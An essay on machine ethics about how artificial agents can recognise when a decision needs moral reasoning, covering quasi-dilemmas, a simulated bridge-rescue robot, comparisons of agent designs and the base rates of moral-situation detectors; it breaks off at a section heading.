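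Relevance also depends on the context. The time of a post might matter on a platform that hides violent images until after children's bedtime. Where the time doesn't matter, changing it shouldn't change which factors are relevant. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to language models with the criterion that a morally sensitive model should identify substantially the same factors when only irrelevant details change.

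### Four candidate conditions

Baum and Slavkovik call the whole structure of options, context and factors a "moral decision situation". Their definition doesn't require any option to have a morally relevant factor, so formally it also covers a choice between two identical paper clips. But its parts suggest some conditions for when moral reasoning is needed:

1. The agent has at least two feasible options.
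2. At least one option has a morally relevant factor.
3. The options differ in their morally relevant factors.
4. No default known to be safe already settles the answer.

The options and the factors come from Baum and Slavkovik, but the four conditions are an inference from their model and from other work on artificial agents, and each condition has counterexamples.

The driver of a runaway train whose controls have all jammed has nothing to decide, however many lives are at stake. The condition about options seems right in her case, but an agent can easily miscount its options. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a cat that jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner. The robot starts up quickly, and the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. If the robot's program listed only "resume cleaning", it would not register a decision,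 although the robot could have stayed where it was. The count must therefore include inaction and any feasible options missing from the agent's list.

Slavkovik (2022) comes close to stating the relevance condition in *Automating Moral Reasoning*. She holds that in ordinary decision-making an agent considers only its own objectives, preferences and constraints, while in moral decision-making it also considers those of others. For example, she strongly prefers meat to tofu, but she can rank the vegan dishes higher because producing them doesn't make animals suffer.

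In moral reasoning, the interests of others must matter for their own sake. It isn't enough to consider what others want, as a chess player does when she thinks about her opponent's plans only to beat him. Which interests matter in this way depends on the moral theory. If animals had no moral standing, the choice between meat and tofu might involve no morally relevant factor. Slavkovik cites a proposal by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that represents a moral theory as a specification of which properties matter in each context and how.

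The condition is also hard to check. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning in AI, current systems have no general method for identifying morally relevant features before they apply a norm. Some philosophers think nobody could codify such a method.

Even an agent that could identify every morally relevant factor would find such factors in nearly every decision. Lander University's *Ethics*, a set of course notes, considers a definition under which a decision is of moral concern if it could help or harm oneself or others. Very few decisions fall outside that definition.

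The condition about differences deals with many of these cases. Suppose a robot is carrying blood to a patient and can take either of two empty corridors of the same length. Each option has a weighty moral factor, since the patient needs the blood, but the choice of corridor makes no moral difference.

Sophie's choice is a counterexample to this condition. If the relevant factor is "a child dies", giving up her son and giving up her daughter have the same factor, so the agent would treat the choice like the choice of corridor. Recording who is affected fixes this by making the son's death and the daughter's death different factors, but it also causes some false alarms. For example, a robot that brings identical meals to two patients would now detect a moral difference in who waits ten seconds longer.

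Another counterexample is an office program that must choose between two drafts of a letter that make the same false claim to the same customer. The drafts do not differ morally, but the program should not send either. If it includes sending nothing among its options, then the options do differ morally.

The condition about defaults comes from how designers already build machines. Slavkovik describes a classification by the philosopher James Moor, in which an "implicit ethical agent" either cannot choose unethical options or receives options that people have already evaluated, while an "explicit ethical agent" can evaluate options itself. An implicit agent doesn't need to reason about the cases its designers have dealt with.

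But a default that is safe in one context can be dangerous in another. In one of Scheutz's examples, a warehouse robot stops whenever a person comes close. This is normally sensible, but a worker who was about to dash past runs into the robot because it has stopped. An agent can therefore rely on a default only in contexts where people have checked it, and must be able to tell when it has left them. Slavkovik reports a refinement of Moor's classification in which even implicit agents must recognise that a situation needs moral decision-making, although they then defer to a person. Scheutz goes further and argues that any ordinary decision can become morally charged. If he is right, no designer can list tasks that never need checking.

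The condition about defaults also differs from the others because it concerns whether the agent has to reason now, not whether the situation raises a moral question. A person who returns a lost wallet out of habit has faced a moral question without having to reason about it.

| Condition after the changes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| There are at least two feasible options, including inaction and options the agent has not listed | Baum and Slavkovik for the options; the minimum of two is inferred |
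| At least one option has a factor that counts morally, usually because it affects others whose interests matter for their own sake | Baum and Slavkovik for the factors; Slavkovik for the interests of others |
| The options differ in such factors, when each factor records who is affected | Inferred |
| No default that people have checked for this context settles the answer | Inferred from Slavkovik and Scheutz |

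### Quasi-dilemmas

Sometimes an agent evaluates its options and finds something wrong with all of them. *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* defines a quasi-dilemma by two conditions:

1. The agent is aware of several courses of action, one of which may be inaction, and each of them violates some of the moral requirements it knows about.
2. The agent is not immediately aware of a course of action that satisfies all its moral requirements.

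Both conditions concern what the agent knows. Suppose two drivers are in identical runaway trains, and only one of them knows that a lever behind the seat works an emergency brake. The driver who doesn't know this is in a quasi-dilemma, even though her train has the same lever.

An agent may fail to see a solution because it has too many possible plans to examine, in which case it needs to think longer. Or it may lack some fact about the world, such as what the lever does, in which case it may have to look around or try something.

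A quasi-dilemma is solvable if the agent can take some course of action that meets every requirement. The agent can prove this by finding one such course of action, but proving that a quasi-dilemma is unsolvable requires ruling out every possible plan, which is usually impractical. An unsolvable quasi-dilemma may still not be a moral dilemma in the standard sense, because one requirement may override the others.

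The paper gives the example of a military drone that has identified a terrorist who will soon kill twelve innocent people. If the drone fires now, it will also hit four civilians nearby. A system that can only choose between firing and not firing would treat this as a dilemma. But the drone might find another angle of attack, or draw the terrorist away from the civilians. Even an outside observer may not know whether this would work, since it depends partly on the terrorist's state of mind.

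The main argument for searching for a way out is that an agent that treats a solvable quasi-dilemma as a dilemma is certain to violate some requirement. A search might also find an option that violates a less serious requirement. The philosopher Philippa Foot made a similar point about people, who in many dilemmas have to think hard about a way out before they conclude that the conflict is real.

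But searching takes time. In the paper's version of the train case, the driver has about ten seconds before the junction. If she is still searching after that, she can no longer divert the train. An agent therefore needs a rule that stops the search while it still has time to carry out the least bad plan it has found. Physical experiments are also risky because pulling an unfamiliar lever could make things worse or prevent a solution. Shouting and waving at the workers on the track is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the paper suggests that such actions may even be obligatory.

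The paper doesn't discuss asking a person, but asking is often the easiest way to explore. In one of Scheutz's examples, a robot looks after an elderly person who wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but it must consult a remote supervisor first, and its wireless connection is down. Scheutz presents this as a moral dilemma, in a loose sense of the term, between giving the drug without permission and letting the patient suffer. It is also a quasi-dilemma, because the robot might be able to reach the supervisor on the patient's telephone or fetch a neighbour. The robot still has to decide how long to keep trying while the patient is in pain.

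Gathering information can put other people at risk too. Scheutz imagines a robotic military vehicle carrying wounded soldiers when others call for rescue from behind enemy lines. The vehicle could take a detour to find out how strong the enemy is, but this would endanger the people on board. In such a case, deciding whether to gather more information itself calls for moral reasoning.

### Noticing a moral issue and judging it

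Psychologists have long treated noticing a moral issue and judging it as separate abilities. The best-known model, James Rest's, divides ethical decision-making into sensitivity, judgement, intention and action. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* describes sensitivity as noticing that one's actions may affect others and identifying who could be harmed. *Chinese insurance agents in “bad barrels”* adds the business ethics researcher Scott Reynolds's distinction between moral awareness, which is determining that a situation has moral content, and moral sensitivity, which is the ability to do so. A program that flags a situation as moral produces something like awareness, and its sensitivity is how well it does this across many situations.

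Rest hypothesized that the components of morality are distinct, so someone could be bad at noticing a moral problem but judge it well once she sees it. Earlier studies had found that competence in one component did not predict competence in another. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested the hypothesis on records from 385 students in a dental ethics curriculum that measured each component separately. The paper took its data on sensitivity from transcribed responses and its data on judgement from scores before and after the teaching.

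Other evidence suggests that people notice what their work has trained them to notice. *Moral sensitivity in business* (Schmocker, Tanner and colleagues, 2021) cites Jennifer Jordan's finding that business managers, compared with academics, were less likely to detect moral issues than business issues in ambiguous stories. In the paper's own study, 1,250 German and Swiss employees read about problems in a company and rated how important it was to consider certain moral and business values. People who gave more weight to moral values also tended to give slightly more weight, not less, to business values. Employees in education, health and social work scored a little higher on moral sensitivity than those in industry, trade and construction (5.21 against 4.99 on a seven-point scale), and the two groups scored the same on business sensitivity.

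These scores are limited evidence of what people notice, because participants rated statements that the researchers gave them. Someone who would never have thought of fairness may still rate it highly when she sees it on a list. The study also did not measure how well people judged the cases, so it cannot show that sensitivity and judgement are separate.

Thomas Jones's 1991 theory of moral intensity is about the issue instead of the person. It holds that people respond more readily to some moral issues than to others, depending on six factors:

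- magnitude of consequences: how much harm or benefit is at stake;
- probability of effect: how likely it is;
- temporal immediacy: how soon it will happen;
- proximity: how close the agent feels to the people affected;
- social consensus: how far people agree that the act is wrong or right;
- concentration of effect: whether the harm falls heavily on a few people or lightly on many.

In *Moral intensity and ethical sensitivity in pre-service therapeutic sciences clinicians*, Naudé and Bornman (2026) tested whether moral intensity is related to what people notice. They gave 120 final-year students of physiotherapy and related subjects twelve short clinical cases, which two experts rated for intensity. The students chose ethical principles from a list and described the ethical concerns they saw. The more intense a case was, the more students described its concerns well (r = 0.81), but intensity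 had almost no relation to how many chose a relevant principle (r = −0.10). In one of the most intense cases, 95.5 per cent described the concerns well, but only 28.5 per cent chose a relevant principle.

The correlation rests on only twelve cases, all of which the experts rated between 20 and 28 on a scale from 6 to 30. It therefore provides little evidence about low-intensity cases, which people are most likely to miss. The instructions also asked for ethical concerns, so the students knew there were some to find. *Ethical Decision-Making in the Domain of Whistle-Blowing* found mixed support for Jones's theory among people who observe misconduct at work. Some factors mattered more than others, and the factors that predicted people's judgements differed from those that predicted their intention to report.

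Moral intensity may help explain what people notice, but it is a poor guide to what deserves their attention. Harm to a stranger is no less serious because it happens far away, and a practice that nearly everyone accepts can still wrong someone. A designer could reasonably use magnitude and probability to decide which cases an agent should examine first. If she also used proximity and social consensus, the agent might overlook some of the same moral problems that people do.

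### Omissions, small risks and accumulated harm

Omissions are difficult because an agent is always failing to do countless things. Suppose the robot carrying blood passes a patient who has fallen on the floor. Its program lists only routes, but it could stop and call a nurse. A program that blocks forbidden actions would not help, because driving past is not on its list. Scheutz points out that a robot that refrains from a forbidden action may end up doing nothing when doing nothing is also wrong.

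On the other hand, a robot that considered every good deed it could do would never deliver any blood. A workable compromise is to count an omission as an option when the agent can help someone and has some sign that they need it. This would cover the patient on the floor, but not a patient who might have fallen in a room the robot has no reason to enter.

Very small risks pose a similar problem, since almost any action could conceivably hurt someone. For an agent that is uncertain about the context, Baum and Slavkovik propose multiplying an option's moral value in each possible context by the probability of that context and adding up the results. Suppose taking a shortcut gives a delivery robot a one in ten million chance of injuring someone, and an injury counts as a loss of 1,000 points. The expected loss is 0.0001 points, which is tiny but not zero.

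A designer can have the agent ignore expected losses below a cut-off. The cut-off should apply to the expected loss and not to the probability alone, or the agent would ignore a one in ten million chance of destroying a city. People have to choose the cut-off before the agent can use it, and that choice is also a moral judgement.

A cut-off can fail badly when the same decision recurs. If a fleet of robots takes the shortcut ten million times a year, it will injure about one person a year on average, even though no single trip comes near a cut-off of, say, 0.001 points. The designer should therefore also apply the check to the rule that tells robots to take the shortcut, using the total expected loss from all the trips.

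The hardest cases are those in which a single decision seems to make no difference. If a moderation agent removes one copy of the "Napalm Girl" photograph, the public will know as much about the war as before, but if every platform removes every copy, an important historical record may disappear from public view. Moral philosophers disagree about whether an act can be wrong when it does no harm by itself but belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Baum and Slavkovik mention this problem of collective action only in passing, and their model evaluates one decision at a time. An agent built on it would need a factor such as "applies a rule that removes every copy", or a person who reviews its removals as a whole.

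## Placing identification before judgement in an artificial agent

A judgement procedure starts from a list of options and a list of requirements. If either list is wrong, the procedure cannot correct it. Even with a flawless procedure, the robot carrying blood will drive past the patient on the floor if the list of options does not include stopping to call a nurse. If the program never flags the situation as a moral one, the procedure will not run.

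Designers have often taken this input for granted. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) surveyed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics and found that the case studies either gathered evidence in a very simple way or took the facts from an outside source, then concentrated on the reasoning that followed. One of these systems, the "ethical governor" designed by Ronald Arkin and colleagues, vetoes unlawful attacks by autonomous weapons. It examines only decisions that involve lethal force, and its designers assumed that the weapon could reliably tell targets from other people. Such a governor could apply the laws of war perfectly and still let the weapon kill a civilian it had mistaken for a soldier.

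A separate identification step also lets engineers tell which part of an agent has failed. Dennis and Fisher propose a design in which several "evidential reasoners" each detect one kind of ethical feature, such as a threat to safety or privacy, and pass their findings to an "ethical arbiter" that makes the judgement. Engineers could then verify the arbiter's logic without also verifying the reasoners' accuracy.

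The strongest reason for an agent to identify its situation before judging what to do is that different situations require different responses, as they do for a person. The agent should get on with its task in a plain choice, act on the stronger requirement in a resolvable conflict, and look for another option in a quasi-dilemma. In a dilemma, it needs a response that people have chosen in advance, such as asking someone or picking at random.

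### The procedure

The procedure below combines steps from several designs. None of them contains all eight.

| Step | What the agent does | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List options | Collects the things it could do now, including nothing | A list of options |
| 2. Find morally relevant factors | Looks for features of each option that count morally, and records who is affected | A list of factors for each option |
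| 3. Derive requirements | Works out what the factors require, and notes whether each requirement is moral, legal or of another kind | A list of requirements |
| 4. Test joint satisfiability | Looks for an option that meets every requirement | Such an option, or the requirements that clash |
| 5. Apply priorities | Checks whether one of the clashing requirements overrides the others | "Overrides", "neither overrides" or "unknown", and the best option so far |
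| 6. Search for further options | Thinks longer, looks around or asks someone, up to a deadline | New options, which go back to step 2 |
| 7. Label the situation | Applies the definitions | A plain choice, a moral choice without conflict, a resolvable conflict, an unresolved conflict or a dilemma |
| 8. Hand over | Passes the label and all the lists to the judgement procedure or to a person | A complete description of the case |

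Most decisions do not require every step of the procedure. If the agent finds no morally relevant difference between its options at step 2, it labels the situation a plain choice and continues with its task. If it finds an option at step 4 that meets every requirement, it can skip the next two steps.

The agent should apply priorities before searching for further options, even though a new option could make the priorities unnecessary, because it may run out of time during the search and should then already know which option to fall back on. The search is still worthwhile once a priority has been applied. For example, a man who may break a promise in order to save a life should still prefer to save the life and keep the promise if he can.

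Step 5 is close to judgement, because an agent that knows which requirement overrides the other can usually tell what to do. The step compares requirements but does not yet classify any option as permissible. A designer could move it into the judgement procedure, but then the label would no longer distinguish a resolvable conflict from a dilemma.

The outputs "neither overrides" and "unknown" need to stay separate, because only the first can make a case a dilemma.

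### The robot on the bridge

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot that carries out several of these steps. The robot must deliver a package from the northern shore of a river to the southern, and the only crossing is a narrow bridge. People wander at random and sometimes fall into the water. If the robot moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out. At each time step, the robot can move up, down, left or right, stay idle, or pull out a person on a neighbouring square.

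The robot has two default rules:

- δ₁: if someone is on the bridge (B), wait (W).
- δ₂: if someone is drowning (D), rescue them (R).

Now suppose that one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the robot's way to the first. The robot works out which of its six actions could be the first step in meeting each requirement:

- First(W) = {left, right, up, idle, pull out}
- First(R) = {down}
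- First(W) ∩ First(R) = ∅

"Pull out" achieves nothing here because the drowning person is too far away, but it is compatible with waiting. Comparing the options with the requirements gives the same result.

| Option | Wait while someone is on the bridge | Rescue the drowning person |
|---|---|---|
| Down, onto the bridge | Violates | Meets |
| Left, right, up, idle or pull out | Meets | Violates |

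Because the intersection is empty, the robot adds ¬(W ∧ R) to the facts B and D. For each set of rules it could accept, it then works out which rules would be binding if it accepted that set. A rule is binding if it meets three conditions: its "if" part is true, nothing the robot has accepted contradicts its conclusion, and no conflicting rule of higher priority defeats it. Baum and colleagues follow John Horty in calling a set a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given that set.

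| Rules accepted | Rules that are then binding | Proper scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| None | δ₁ and δ₂ | No |
| δ₁ | δ₁ | Yes |
| δ₂ | δ₂ | Yes |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | None, because their conclusions contradict ¬(W ∧ R) | No |

The two proper scenarios are like the two extensions in David's case, where he could keep either promise but not both. If neither rule has priority, the robot picks one scenario at random. If it picks {δ₁}, the program removes "down" from its options, and the robot chooses whichever of the other five best serves its delivery. *Acting for the Right Reasons* adopts the disjunctive reading of Horty's logic, so the robot's overall obligation is only O(W ∨ R), which it meets whichever scenario it picks.

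Lisa Dargasz reworks the case in her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. In her version, the first rule forbids the robot from pushing anyone off the bridge, and a robot that accepts only this rule may walk left with its package while the other person drowns. She explains the random choice as a way to avoid paralysis. Philosophers illustrate such paralysis with Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two equally good piles of hay.

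The random choice favours pushing, because in both versions of the algorithm the robot draws again at every time step, and a push cannot be undone. If the two scenarios are equally likely and the person stays on the bridge, the chance that the robot is still waiting after five draws is only 1 in 32. To give the two requirements an equal chance, a designer would have to make the robot keep to its first draw until the situation changed.

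Baum and colleagues call the case a moral dilemma in a weak sense that requires only a conflict between moral requirements. They do not claim that the robot has no right action. By the standard definition, the case is a dilemma only if neither requirement overrides the other. An empty list of priorities does not show this, because it may just mean that nobody has taught the robot which requirement matters more. The procedure above would therefore label the case an unresolved conflict.

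### How the label changes

Small changes to the facts can produce any of the other labels. The life ring and the second drowning person in this table are additions to the published case.

| Situation | Option that meets every requirement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on the bridge or in the water | Any | Plain choice |
| Someone is on the bridge and nobody is in the water | Wait | Moral choice without conflict |
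| Someone is on the bridge, and someone is drowning next to the robot | Pull the person out | Moral choice without conflict |
| Someone is on the bridge, and someone is drowning beyond it | None known | Unresolved conflict |
| The same, with a life ring within reach | Throw the ring | Moral choice without conflict, once the robot notices the ring |
| The same without the ring, but the robot has learned that rescue has priority | None known | Resolvable conflict |
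| The same with the priority, but two people are drowning beyond the bridge and the robot can save only one | None known | Dilemma, if neither rescue overrides the other |

If someone is drowning next to the robot, it can pull that person out without going onto the bridge. Both rules still apply, but the robot accepts them together because "pull out" is now a first step towards meeting each. An agent that reported a conflict whenever both rules applied would get this case wrong.

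The life ring does the same by adding a seventh action, "throw", to both sets. Before the robot notices the ring, it is in a quasi-dilemma that it could solve. The test for proper scenarios would not help the robot, because it uses only the actions already on the list, so the procedure needs a step that searches for further options.

The robot learns priorities from a "moral judge", which may be a person or a program. Suppose the robot has waited, and the judge objects that it should have rescued the person because she was drowning. The robot adds this rule if it lacks it, then ranks it above every rule in the scenario it acted on. This gives δ₁ < δ₂, so δ₂ defeats δ₁ and {δ₂} is the only proper scenario left. The method can also teach the robot unnecessary priorities. If the scenario had also contained a rule unrelated to the conflict, the robot would have ranked that rule below rescue as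 well.

When two people are drowning, the priority determines that the robot should cross the bridge, but not whom it should save. The published robot would not detect this problem, because "Someone is drowning" is true whether one person is drowning or two, so δ₂ produces a single requirement. In Dargasz's simulation, the judge expects the robot to rescue whoever fell in first. This lets the robot act, but it hardly shows that the first person's claim overrides the second's. A separate rule for each person would reveal the conflict, because the rules would require the robot to go in different directions. Dargasz suggests separate rules for people and animals so that a robot could rank them, and the same approach would work for individuals.

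### The option that the robot missed

A supposed dilemma in one of Dargasz's experiments turned out to be a quasi-dilemma, because there was a way to satisfy both requirements. She compared her robot with a rival that learned from numerical rewards for rescuing people and penalties for pushing them. The rival waited for the bridge to clear and still reached the drowning person in time. Dargasz's robot went straight ahead and pushed the other person into the water, though it also rescued everyone.

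Her robot missed the solution because of how it represents the duty to rescue. In each state, the duty allows only the action chosen by a neural network that has learned to reach people in the water as quickly as possible. Waiting even for a moment therefore violates the duty. If the duty had been to rescue the person before she drowned, "idle" would have been a first step towards meeting both requirements, and the robot would have found no conflict.

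The same representation could also create conflicts in versions of the simulation with two or three bridges. If two bridges offer equally short routes and the network happens to choose the one with someone on it, the robot would report a conflict even though it could take the other bridge.

Dargasz argues that the rival's success is unimpressive because, in training, the rival had in effect learned how long people in this simulation take to drown, information it would not have at a real river. That is a good reason not to trust the rival, but it is also a reason to record the time left as unknown, so that the robot can try to find it out, rather than define rescue in a way that rules out waiting.

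### When other agents start to reason morally

Other designs place the check at different points. ETHAN, which Dennis and Fisher developed with colleagues, treats normal operation as ethical because engineers have tested or verified it beforehand. It reasons about ethics only in exceptional circumstances, when the system has to rely on planning or learning methods that are hard to verify. In the case study on unmanned aircraft, a planner proposed several plans and marked each with the principles it would violate, such as causing a collision or breaking the Rules of the Air. ETHAN then ranked the plans using an ethical policy for that context.

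The designers proved that ETHAN would choose a plan that violated a principle only if every other available plan was worse. This guarantee about judgement is valuable, but it covers only the plans that the planner proposed and assumes that the planner marked them correctly. ETHAN's ethical reasoning also starts in response to an engineering condition rather than a moral one. An aircraft on a routine flight might pass over people signalling for help without triggering that reasoning, because nothing about the flight would count as exceptional.

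*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes an agent with a "moral council" that contains a representative for each stakeholder. The agent first checks whether all the representatives agree that some available action is ethical. If they do, it takes that action. If they disagree, or regard every action as unethical, it combines their norms by working out which arguments defeat which.

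In one example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police. The law requires a call to the police. Under the family's norms, the parents should know and the police should then not be involved. The manufacturer doesn't want to report its customers unless the law requires it. An argument that the drug might be medicinal fails because the home has observed that it is not. Two sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against.

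To choose between them, the house ranks the values behind the arguments, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. If it compares the most important value on each side, legality wins and the house calls the police. If it compares the least important values, the two sides tie, because health is the lowest value on both. So the outcome depends on a technical rule for comparing sets of values, which the family may not know about.

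This check detects disagreement, which is different from detecting a moral dilemma. The smart home faces a conflict between legal, family and commercial norms, but there may or may not be a moral requirement on each side. If all the stakeholders shared a blind spot, the council would approve an action that seriously wronged an outsider. The council also can't add to the three options, so the house could not choose to talk to the teenager first, however good the arguments for doing so.

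Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Moral Rebel Agents*. They reject moral reasoning as a standalone module and build it into how an agent carries out its task. Their agents drive a rescue vehicle to a victim the user has assigned, and may come across other victims on the way. Each victim has a deadline, and the agents have a norm against entering hazardous areas.

In one example, the user sends the vehicle to rescue John, and Sheila turns out to be nearby. An agent that combines the norm with a calculation of overall benefit picks up Sheila, and John's deadline passes. A "dutiful" agent makes a detour only if the detour is allowed, increases overall benefit, and still lets it rescue John in time, so it leaves Sheila and goes to John. In 1,000 random scenarios where hazards caused no delay, the dutiful agent completed its assigned rescue 81 per cent of the time,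 compared with 51 per cent for the agent without the last condition. It also rescued more people on average, 1.54 compared with 1.36.

These agents show that a single check at the start of a task is not enough, since nobody knew about Sheila when the vehicle set off. This is not evidence that an agent can do without the identification step, because the condition that John must still be reachable is a test of joint satisfiability. The agent considers a detour only if it has room on board and the waiting victim is within five squares and outside the hazardous areas. These restrictions determine which situations count as moral ones. If a victim lies inside a hazardous area, the duty to rescue conflicts with the norm against entering, but the dutiful agent drives past without registering a conflict.

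The agent is also built to choose John whenever it can save only one of John and Sheila, because the user assigned him. Whether an assignment can override a stranger's claim to rescue is a moral question, and a record of the agent's decisions would not show that the question had come up. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues could keep their design and have the agent log such a case as a conflict each time it turned down a detour.

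| Design | When moral reasoning starts | What it takes as given | A situation it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge robot | When a fact in one of its rules is true | The relevant facts and the possible actions | Two people drowning at once |
| ETHAN | In exceptional circumstances | The plans and the principles each one violates | People in need during a routine flight |
| Jiminy | When no option has everyone's approval | The stakeholders, their norms and the options | A wrong that no stakeholder minds |
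| Dutiful agent | When a suitable victim comes within range | The priority of the assigned task | A victim inside a hazardous area |

### Can anyone write down what is relevant?

Graff (2024), who draws on the philosopher John McDowell, objects that recognising what is morally relevant is already a kind of moral judgement, and that nobody can reduce it to rules. On McDowell's view, a kind person sees that a friend is upset and needs to talk, without first collecting neutral facts and applying a principle to them. Seeing this is most of what morality requires of her. If this is right, the identification step contains the hardest part of the problem, and separating it from judgement does not make it easier.

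The bridge robot example partly supports this objection. Dargasz acknowledges that her approach assumes a few propositions capture everything morally relevant about a situation. In one version of the simulation, a person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each time step, and the robot failed to save the person in most runs. It still gave rescue the same priority over not pushing people off the bridge, because "someone is in the water" was just as true when a rescue was unlikely to succeed. A thoughtful person would probably have considered the odds.

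A designer can accept much of this objection and keep the identification step. The argument for the step is that an agent has to find the relevant factors before it classifies the options, even if finding them takes moral skill. The step also does not require a complete set of rules. Baum and colleagues let the robot start with no rules and add one whenever a judge points out a reason it has overlooked. A designer could also use a model that has learned from examples. Agents without a separate step face the same difficulty, since they too need to know which facts matter.

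But a robot that learns from criticism won't learn that drowning matters until it has ignored somebody who was drowning. And if McDowell is right, there will always be new situations that its rules and examples don't cover. The objection is therefore a good reason to use such agents only in settings that people understand well, and to have them ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

### Where should the search for relevant facts stop?

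An agent apparently has to consider a fact to decide that it is irrelevant, and there is no end to the facts it could consider. The person on the bridge may be a strong swimmer, a boat may be coming round the bend, or the package may contain insulin for someone on the southern shore. Each of these facts would change what the robot ought to do, but if the robot tried to check every such fact, it would never get to act. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, after a narrower puzzle in early artificial intelligence about how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged.

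The bridge simulation avoids the problem because the robot receives the morally relevant facts directly from the environment, and only two such facts are possible. Success in the simulation does not show that a robot could identify the same two facts from a camera image of a busy riverbank.

Designers usually make the problem manageable by limiting the agent's search for relevant facts. They can give it a list of factors that matter in its setting, let it look further only when something is unusual, and set a deadline. A limited search can miss facts that matter, but so can people. We blame a driver for failing to notice a child in the road, but not for failing to find out whether her passenger was late for a funeral. Designers can ask what a careful person in the agent's position would have checked, but answering requires a moral judgement that the agent cannot make for them.

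Removing the separate step would not solve this problem, because an agent that evaluates every decision in full still has to evaluate it against some list of features, and somebody has to decide what goes on the list.

### Is there time to run the checks?

Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, argues that most problems posed by ethical theories are intractable. Roughly, the time needed to solve them grows so fast with their size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time. He concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

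He uses a salad bar to explain the difficulty. Some ingredients taste good separately and awful together, so the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

The bridge robot's algorithm has the same weakness, because it tests every set of rules. Two rules give four sets, and thirty give over a billion. Its test for conflicts also runs over sets of rules, and their number can grow just as quickly.

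In practice, few of an agent's rules apply at once. A robot with 30 rules might be in a situation that triggers three of them. In this design, accepting one rule never triggers another, so the robot can ignore the other 27 and test only the eight possible sets of those three. Finding the relevant factors first makes this shortcut possible, so the identification step can reduce the computation needed for the reasoning that follows. Stenseke's results concern the worst case and do not show that typical cases are hard.

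An artificial agent needs a plan for hard cases because it may not find the best answer in time. Stenseke describes this as a trade-off between optimality and efficiency, and gives the example of a self-driving ambulance, which has to be both quick and competent. Dennis and Fisher report that one group of engineers dealt with the trade-off by changing how their robot simulated its options. An early version simulated the results of every available action, and a later version simulated only a sample. Sampling made the robot practical, but could leave out the best action.

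An agent that runs out of time should report an unresolved conflict rather than a dilemma, because it has not ruled out every other option.

### Evaluating every decision

Some systems instead run the full moral evaluation on every decision, without a gate. Dennis and Fisher describe a small humanoid robot that looks after patients and continually compares six actions, including charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer of a problem. It scores each action on several ethical features, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy, and uses a principle that its designers derived from the judgements of ethicists.

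This approach has no gate that could let a moral situation through as a plain choice. It also suits situations that change quickly, since the robot never has to decide when to start reasoning.

One drawback of fully evaluating every decision is the time it takes. Suppose that a full evaluation takes two seconds, a quick check takes a hundredth of a second, and a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day. Evaluating them all would take more than half an hour, and most of that time would be wasted if, as Dennis and Fisher expect, most everyday decisions involve at most one ethical feature. If the robot checks every decision and fully evaluates only the ten that the check flags, the total is 30 seconds. But missing a decision that matters would outweigh the time saved, so the designer should set the check to flag too many decisions rather than too few.

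A more serious drawback is that constant evaluation does not label any situation as a dilemma. A robot that always takes the highest-scoring action will select one in Sophie's position, just as it does when it chooses a corridor. Unless it also records which requirements that action violates, it will have no basis for looking for another option or calling someone. It is also still limited to its list of options, so the robot with six actions could not help a patient who needed a seventh.

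Constant evaluation is probably better for an agent with few options and time to spare, provided that the agent keeps such a record. The agent then runs the first four steps of the procedure every time, and they no longer serve as a gate. An agent with many possible plans and little time will need to run a quick check on every decision and the full procedure on those it flags. Either agent should repeat its check whenever the facts change, because a person may fall into the river after the agent has labelled the crossing a plain choice.

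## Testing whether an agent recognises moral situations

An agent that checks each decision for moral content can err in two ways. It can treat a moral situation as an ordinary choice, or it can flag a choice as moral when nothing moral is at stake.

When an agent fails to recognise a moral situation, the failure often leaves no trace. If the hospital robot drives past a fallen patient, its log shows an ordinary delivery. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes a real case with a worse result. In 2018, a self-driving vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle in a street in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had apparently kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a person and another object. If it had registered that a person was in its way, what it ought to do would have been clear.

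False alarms are easier to notice than missed moral situations, and a single one does little harm. A robot might stop outside a lift to ask a nurse which of two identical corridors it should take. But if it does this twenty times a day, the nurses will stop reading its questions, including any that raise a real moral problem.

How often a detector's flags are right depends on how rare moral decisions are. In an invented example, a robot makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are moral. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the moral ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flags are right.

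| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not moral | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15 per cent. If the designer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, about 50 flags would be false, and nearly two thirds of all flags would be right.

Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what a flag triggers. The 495 false flags would take about 16 minutes in total if each started a two-second evaluation, but they would cause 495 interruptions if each called a nurse.

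Overall accuracy is a poor way to score such a detector. This one is right about 95 per cent of the time, but a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time. A test with equal numbers of moral and non-moral cases can also mislead. With 100 of each, the same detector would raise 90 correct flags and 5 false ones, so about 95 per cent of its flags would be right.

### What a ready-made dilemma gives away

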